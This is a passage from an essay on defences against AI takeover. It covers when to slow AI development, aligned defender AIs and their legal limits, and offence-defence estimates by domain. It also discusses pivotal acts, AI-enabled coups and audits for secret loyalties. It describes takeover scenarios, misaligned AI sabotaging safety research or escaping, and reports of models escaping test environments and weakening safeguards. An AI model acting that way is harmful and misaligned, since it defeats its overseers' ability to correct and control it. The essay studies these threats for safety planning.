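If developers can slow down for only a limited time, it seems best to wait to do so until AI can do much of the safety research. In the model above, AI that works ten times as fast as people makes safety work as a whole about 2.7 times as fast. A six-month slowdown at that point would produce as much safety research as people alone could do in about 16 months, compared with six months' worth if the slowdown came before AI was useful.

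That advantage disappears if the later slowdown never happens. Compared with a slowdown that is certain to happen now, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of slowing down later is greater than:

1 / 2.7 ≈ 37%

Racing also creates momentum, which adds to Carlsmith's doubts about braking at the last moment. He also argues that an early pause gives practice for later ones, which can affect the decision about when to pause.

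Suppose there is a 40% chance that developers will use six saved months later, when each is worth 2.7 months of human research. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 6 × 2.7, or about 6.5 months of human research. If they instead spend one month slowing down now, and the practice raises the chance of using the other five to 60%, the expected benefit is 1 + 0.6 × 5 × 2.7, or about 9.1 months. A short early slowdown followed by a longer one could therefore be better than using all six months now or saving them all for later, although nobody knows how much practice would help.

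Waiting also increases the danger. The models most useful for safety research are closer to being able to take over, and anyone who breaks the agreement can use them to race ahead. If developers wait too long, the AI they planned to use as a researcher may already be unsafe to use.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what a slowdown at this stage looks like. The company says it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps building better AI), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called in September for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Staff contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any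 research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that the company attributes this to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

This is encouraging, since a slowdown helps only if people use the time for safety. But the count roughly measures where researchers directed their effort, not what they found. OpenAI's second pause also stopped staff from using the latest models with tools, which research agents need. A company that slows down because its best AI has misbehaved may have to do the safety work without that AI. It would then get much less of the extra research that makes a late slowdown attractive.

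A month of slowdown probably allows more safety research now than it would have a few years ago, because AI agents can run many of the experiments. It is much less clear that developers should postpone all slowdowns to a later stage. The case for waiting depends on AI speeding up the conceptual work too, and there is little evidence of that yet.

### What AI alignment research needs, withstands and fails against

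This defence needs AI below the takeover threshold that can do useful research, and people who can check the results. If it succeeds, it could make AI of any capability safe to use, perhaps even a superintelligence. So far, it has produced no method that anyone has good reason to trust for AI at or above the takeover threshold. It does not by itself stop a hostile AI that already exists. It fails if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, if the AI sabotages or withholds its work, if the AI escapes while doing it, or if capabilities advance before the research is finished.

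## Using an aligned AI to stop a hostile one of equal power

If alignment research succeeds, somebody will be able to build an AI strong enough to take over that reliably does what its operators want. Someone less careful could still build a hostile one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects good people to use their powerful AIs to stop bad people's AIs. Of all the defences against takeover, this one most clearly needs an intent-aligned AI that is capable of takeover itself.

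LeCun's plan assumes that good people will have an aligned AI to stop a hostile one. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, objects that nobody will have an aligned AI if nobody can solve the technical problem of alignment. Even a perfectly aligned AI might lose to a hostile one of equal strength, or its owners might use it to seize power.

### What the law would let a defender do

The law that binds an AI's operators would also bind the AI, so Otto and SammyDMartin describe five legal forms a defensive AI could take, each resembling an existing institution.

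| Legal form | What it could do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attacks | It has few legal options on anyone else's computers |
| Police | Act against a lawbreaking AI within its own state | The hostile AI may break no law, or never enter the territory |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | It normally can't act against its own citizens, and other states may see its actions as an act of war |
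| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad, sometimes outside local law | Other states may retaliate if they discover it |
| Sovereign | Run the functions of a state and do anything the constitution allows | It may need a democratic mandate of its own, which people may refuse |

Suppose a hostile AI escapes from a laboratory in California and copies itself to servers in Brazil and Poland. A security company's AI could remove it from its clients' computers. An American police AI could pursue other copies inside the United States once they had broken a law, but the Brazilian and Polish authorities would have to deal with the rest. An army or security service could act abroad sooner, but it would risk conflict with the countries it was trying to protect.

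An aligned AI can legally stop a hostile one if the hostile AI's owner agrees, and an owner who has lost control will probably welcome the help. But some owners may want their AI to take over, and others may not believe that it could. In those cases, perhaps only a police AI could legally act, and only after a crime. An AI that gained power entirely by persuasion and legal purchases might never give the police grounds to intervene.

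Legislators could close part of this gap in advance, for example by making it a crime to run an AI that hides copies of itself. Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could threaten people, and would be hard to pass while few voters understand the danger. Breaking the law instead would be worse. They expect public backlash to grow with the power of the AI that breaks it, so a very powerful defender might have to take over the world to get away with even a small offence.

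### Whether a law-abiding defender would lose

A hostile AI can break into servers, steal money, use it to hire people, and blackmail others. A defender that has to ask permission for each step is slower, and the hostile AI could keep copying itself while the defender waited for a court order.

The defender has advantages too. It can openly buy chips, pay staff and speak on television, and it can ask the police, the armed forces and data centre companies for help. People have reason to believe what it tells them, at least if they trust its operators. A fugitive AI has to get all of this by theft or deception, and each attempt might expose it.

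Courts have also let defenders act on other people's computers. In April 2021 a judge authorised the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned American servers running Microsoft Exchange, without asking the owners first. But the warrant came more than five weeks after Microsoft announced the attacks, and it covered only computers in the United States. Governments that want a defensive AI to act within hours will need to agree before an emergency on the rules and on who may apply them.

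The defender's greater resources help more with some kinds of defence than others. Suppose it has 100 times as much computing power as the attacker but has to guard 1,000 equally important places. If it divides its effort evenly and the attacker concentrates on one place, the attacker has ten times as much computing power there. Software patches avoid this problem because the defender can write a patch once and send it to everyone, whereas each site needs its own guards and air filters. A rich, law-abiding defender should therefore do relatively well in computer security, provided that people install its patches, and worse where each building needs separate protection.

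The legal argument is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that the attacker wins. Otto and SammyDMartin claim only that offence beats defence if the attacker's freedom outweighs the defender's resources and the difference is decisive.

### Estimates for each domain

Their speculative estimates of the offence-defence balance also cover what AI could add to each side.

| Domain | Balance at present | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
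|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours the attacker | Rapid design and production of new pathogens | Faster detection, local production of treatments, vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Computer security | Moderately favours the attacker | Automatic discovery of flaws, self-copying | Proofs about code, automatic patching, more secure hardware |
| Persuading whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favours the attacker | Propaganda on a huge scale | Automatic fact-checking, tools against manipulation |
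| Persuading individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments that exploit one person's weaknesses | Personal AI advisers that spot manipulation |
| Physical defence | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, faster response, lasers against drones |
| Economic resources | Uncertain | Income from legal and illegal work | Aligned AI that already does the profitable work |

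Research from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to three of these estimates. In biology, the update to DNA-screening software suggests that defenders can regain some protection at one chokepoint. In computer security, the growing backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that attackers still have a moderate advantage outside well-funded products such as browsers. The debate experiments showed that argument can mislead people as well as correct them, so neither side has a clear lead in persuading individuals.

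All this research used AI below takeover level, so it is weak evidence about a contest between two much stronger systems. Some of the proposed defences would also face the legal problem. A self-spreading vaccine would reach people who had not agreed to take it, and Otto and SammyDMartin are unsure whether it would be legal or acceptable.

Of the domains in the table, the economic one looks least promising for defenders. Aligned AI can take over legal business and leave less for a hostile AI to earn, but it can't compete for income from theft. A hostile AI might also need very little money. If winning in one domain is enough for takeover, a good average across domains doesn't protect defenders, because the attacker can choose the domain where they are weakest.

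### Byrnes's reasons to expect the good AI to fail

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good AI enough to give it the freedom and resources it needs. In some cases the only sure defence would be to prevent the bad AI from existing, which a defender that waits for an attack can't do.

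His main worry is a ruthless attack soon after such AI appears, before people have strengthened their networks and institutions, especially one that provokes a nuclear war. This would be hard for any defender to stop, because the missiles already exist and an AI that didn't need humans could gain from a war that left everyone else worse off. A defender of equal intelligence would have to prevent every false alarm and forged order in several countries, most of which would refuse to give a foreign AI access to their weapons.

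Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He thinks drastic options are more likely to work. Someone could forcibly prevent all AI of this kind, or people could build a huge defensive system after an AI disaster had persuaded them to. They could also use a friendly AI that isn't corrigible, meaning it wouldn't let people correct it or shut it down. That AI could act without waiting for permission, but nobody could fix any mistake its developers had made in its values. He thinks none of these options is likely to happen, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AI so aggressively.

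The argument about trust is the most original of these points because it applies even when the defending AI is aligned. If its operators can't verify that it is loyal, they will sensibly require human approval for every important action. A hostile AI of equal strength has no such restriction, which gives it a practical advantage that a laboratory comparison would not show. That gap closes only as people get better at telling loyal AI from disloyal AI.

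### Buterin's case for the second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories, then releases a dozen pathogens that spread unnoticed through the world's cities. In mid-2030 it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

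Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives enormous powers to the leading AI while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

He estimates that three measures together could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air might cut it fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by half as much again:

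4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He expects this to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One measles case infects about 12 to 18 people when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring the number to between 0.7 and 1, just low enough to keep an outbreak from growing. With a tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people and the outbreak would grow. Constant genetic monitoring of the environment would also make it hard for a pathogen to spread unnoticed.

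Buterin expects that such an attack would harm people, but he argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk one that would probably fail in part. Making partial failure likely is much easier than protecting people completely, though it deters only an AI that has something to lose.

His argument has three preconditions. Many separate local authorities must run physical security, so that no single AI controls all of it. The hostile AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it mustn't control public information so completely that nobody prepares.

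He thinks defenders will eventually win against hackers, because developers with good AI can find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. To protect people from persuasion, he wants everyone to have a personal AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Anyone targeted by a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader. If time is short, giving such advisers to politicians, officials and key company staff might be enough.

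Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked people with this general hope why nobody had built an AI to talk users out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. The question is fair because even a defence that is easy to build can come too late to prevent harm if no one has a strong reason to build it earlier.

### What Buterin and his critics disagree about

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly AI and a competent company could counter any one method of attack, and that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario. But he doubts that anybody would have both a friendly AI close enough behind the leader and the freedom to use it.

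A simple condition separates the points in dispute. Let L be how many months the defender's AI is behind the hostile one, D the months needed to build and install protection once the defender has it, and T the months that the hostile AI needs to prepare a winning attack. The defence is ready in time if:

L + D < T

| Situation (invented figures) | L | D | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker has to build factories first | 6 | 12 | 24 | 6 months to spare |
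| The attacker can use what already exists | 6 | 12 | 9 | 9 months late |
| The same attack, with most protection already installed | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 month to spare |
| As above, but sabotage adds 6 months | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 months late |

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too long, because AI would be improving so quickly by then. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning an AI to delay a careful company by more than that. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, replied that a six-month lead matters little if both takeover and defence need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

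Davidson's point helps only if T is measured in years. Whatever slows the attacker's work on factories also slows the defender's work on filters, since both are physical. The attacker can also choose a method that needs little construction, such as starting a nuclear war, and the defender has to be prepared for whichever method it picks. This makes hardening in advance the most valuable part of Buterin's plan. It's also the only part people can carry out without a friendly superintelligence.

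Who controls the resources matters as much as speed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI already has the trust of its company and the American government, and rival companies have merged with that company or gone out of business. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, adds that every defensive technology would then come from AI, and all the best AIs would belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce the protection that mattered, or produce a poor version.

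Davidson suggested a test for this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, the company would have evidence against the AI and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too ambiguous. He made a comparison with OpenAI: experts could list reforms it ought to make to prevent a concentration of power, but its failure to make them wouldn't convince everyone that it was acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden, a colleague of Davidson's, answered that the test could work if a company's whole staff distrusted the AI and insisted on an explanation. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI.

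At the end of 2026, the lead looks short. Anthropic and OpenAI build the two leading models, and the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. This supports Buterin's view. But having several strong AIs helps only if at least one is aligned. Demski points out that even thousands of companies would train AI by similar methods on similar data, so their models might share the same faults. Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might instead offer to defend people in exchange for most of the universe's resources. However, people would have no way to make it keep its promise.

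Buterin would rather defences protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt attackers, because a powerful AI could take over any central system built for hunting. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where it's possible. But he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all day. He thinks it may be safe for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are not.

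*You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt. 1)* makes a political objection that applies to both of them, arguing that people worried about catastrophe put too much effort into speeding up defensive technology and too little into the institutions that manage alliances, investigate risks and neutralise threats. The condition above supports this for at least one term, D, which depends on officials and building owners as much as on inventors.

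### Pivotal acts and many smaller steps

If defenders might not be ready in time, they could try to prevent any hostile AI from appearing. Yudkowsky and others use the term "pivotal act" for a single action, made possible by AI, that ends the danger. The usual example is an aligned AI that uses tiny machines to destroy every advanced AI chip outside its owner's control.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) thinks that if progress is fairly slow, early takeover-level AI would have to use cruder methods. It might hack rival projects to sabotage them, then monitor the whole world for new ones. This could fail or provoke a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve to try.

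One reader saw a contradiction, because Herd also claims that whoever attacks first will probably win, and an attack that can beat every rival would also work as a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the capabilities are the same, but said that decent people would delay using them because the result might be bloody, which leaves the first move to somebody worse. Another commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* distinguished two meanings of "pivotal act". They said that preventing anyone else from gaining control of the world for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling it forever, and would be far less like a conquest.

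The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that aligned AI can reduce the danger in many smaller ways, so there is no need to search for one decisive "pivotal act". It can advance alignment research, provide convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up the opportunities that a hostile AI would have needed to grow quickly. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same year that a company planning a pivotal act makes everyone else afraid of it and so makes conflict more likely. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions contribute to making the world safe.

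Critch also warned that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it, as Yudkowsky reported in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). Yudkowsky himself thought at least some leaders of AI companies would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and said he was pessimistic about what happens after the technology has spread further.

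Christiano and Critch have the better argument while several developers are close together and the dangerous AIs are only slightly stronger than the rest. Small improvements then add up, and a mistake in one isn't disastrous. A pivotal act also invites the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect against any project that might give one state control over the others. But gradual improvement takes time. If one hostile AI pulled far ahead within weeks, few small improvements would still be possible, and the owners of an aligned AI would have to decide whether to attempt a pivotal act.

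### When the defender's owners are the danger

An aligned AI that can defeat any rival can also defeat a government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. In the past, a would-be dictator has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse, but AI could do their work without refusing.

They identify three main risks. Leaders could replace staff with AIs that are loyal to them personally. Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that persists after other institutions adopt the AI. Or a few people could have sole access to abilities, such as strategic planning or hacking, that would make a coup much easier. A defensive AI could involve all three, since its purpose is to have abilities that nobody else can resist, and its operators will want to keep its workings secret.

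Intent alignment makes this danger worse, because the AI does what its operators want. To reduce the danger, developers could train the AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. But it would then no longer be purely intent-aligned, and the developers would have to decide which emergency actions count as a coup. Independent auditors could also check the AI for secret loyalties, and several public bodies could share access to it so that no single leader could use it alone.

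The plotters of a successful coup might not end up in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it while it did so. If they had misjudged its alignment, they would have removed everyone who might have stopped it.

Spreading aligned AI among many owners avoids concentrating power, but Herd worries that one of them would use it to attack. He imagines a growing number of people with AIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order an AI to hide, build robots and computers somewhere remote, and attack once it was strong enough. Each owner would know that the others could do this and that whoever moved first would probably win. Herd expects the most ruthless owner to attack first, because that owner would hesitate least.

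Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others. With n owners, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − 0.99^n

If each owner added an independent 1% chance of an attack per year, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with 100. Over ten years, even five owners would have a 39% chance of an attack. The world has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years, but only nine countries have them, and a nuclear attacker can expect retaliation, while an AI that hid until it was sure of winning might not.

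The calculation treats every attack as a disaster, an assumption Buterin disputes. If most attacks failed, having many owners would be much safer, and each owner would have less reason to strike first. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of such AIs under different governments, but not indefinitely unless they found better ways to cooperate. He hopes the first people to control one will see the danger, declare a worldwide halt and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

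He is also cautious about defence in general. In a comment on Otto and SammyDMartin's essay, he calls their measures a stopgap that could add months or years of safety against roughly human-level AI, but not against AI that invents strategies at a truly superhuman level. They replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might attack, so planners should prepare both for worlds where defence wins and for worlds where it loses.

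### Evidence that would justify the appointment

Anyone who appoints a defensive AI gives it what a hostile AI would want: computing power, permission to enter other people's systems and the freedom to act quickly. Suppose a hostile AI would win with probability h if there were no defender and d if there were a loyal one. Let m be the chance that the defender itself turns on its operators, and assume that it would succeed. Appointing it lowers the total risk only if:

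m < (h − d) / (1 − d)

If a loyal defender would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, people should accept it as long as the chance of betrayal is below about 16%. If the risk is only 1% and the defender would cut it to 0.25%, the limit falls to about 0.75%. People facing a severe threat can therefore reasonably accept much weaker evidence of loyalty. This gives a disloyal AI a reason to exaggerate the threat, so the operators need to estimate the danger using sources the AI can't influence.

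Ordinary tests may do little to lower m, because a disloyal model may recognise them. Suppose people initially put the chance that a model is disloyal at 10%. An audit with no false positives would have to detect about 93% of disloyal models to bring that estimate below 0.75%. One that detected 42%, the rate at which Anthropic's combined auditing agents found a planted flaw, would lower it only to about 6%.

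Convincing evidence that an AI defender is aligned would have to include audits that reliably find hidden goals and secret loyalties in equally capable models, without the auditors knowing which models have them. Some audits should examine a model's internal workings, because a deceptive model can control its behaviour more easily. Outsiders should be able to repeat the audits. The defender should also have a long record of passing up real but limited chances to break rules and of refusing illegal orders from its own operators.

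No evidence this strong exists in late 2026. Developers can test models, read much of their reasoning and catch many faults, but their models have also escaped from test environments, weakened safeguards and broken into other organisations' systems. Nobody could therefore responsibly give a takeover-level model this job by relying on the methods now used to check weaker ones, although none of this proves that today's models secretly want power.

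Governments can still prepare to use a defensive AI without deploying one. They can decide who would authorise it, how a court or parliament could withdraw its powers, and which companies would have to cooperate with it. They can also use weaker AIs for the narrower jobs of finding flaws and watching for intrusions.

### What an aligned defender needs, withstands and fails against

This defence needs an intent-aligned AI at takeover level and operators who have the legal power to use it but won't seize control with it. It might stop a hostile AI of about equal strength, or perhaps a somewhat stronger one if people have already strengthened their defences, but nobody has been able to test this. There is little reason to expect it to stop an AI that is far ahead. It fails if the defending AI is secretly misaligned, if its owners abuse it, if the law or a lack of trust prevents it from acting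 in time, or if attack is easier than defence in any domain where winning is enough for takeover.
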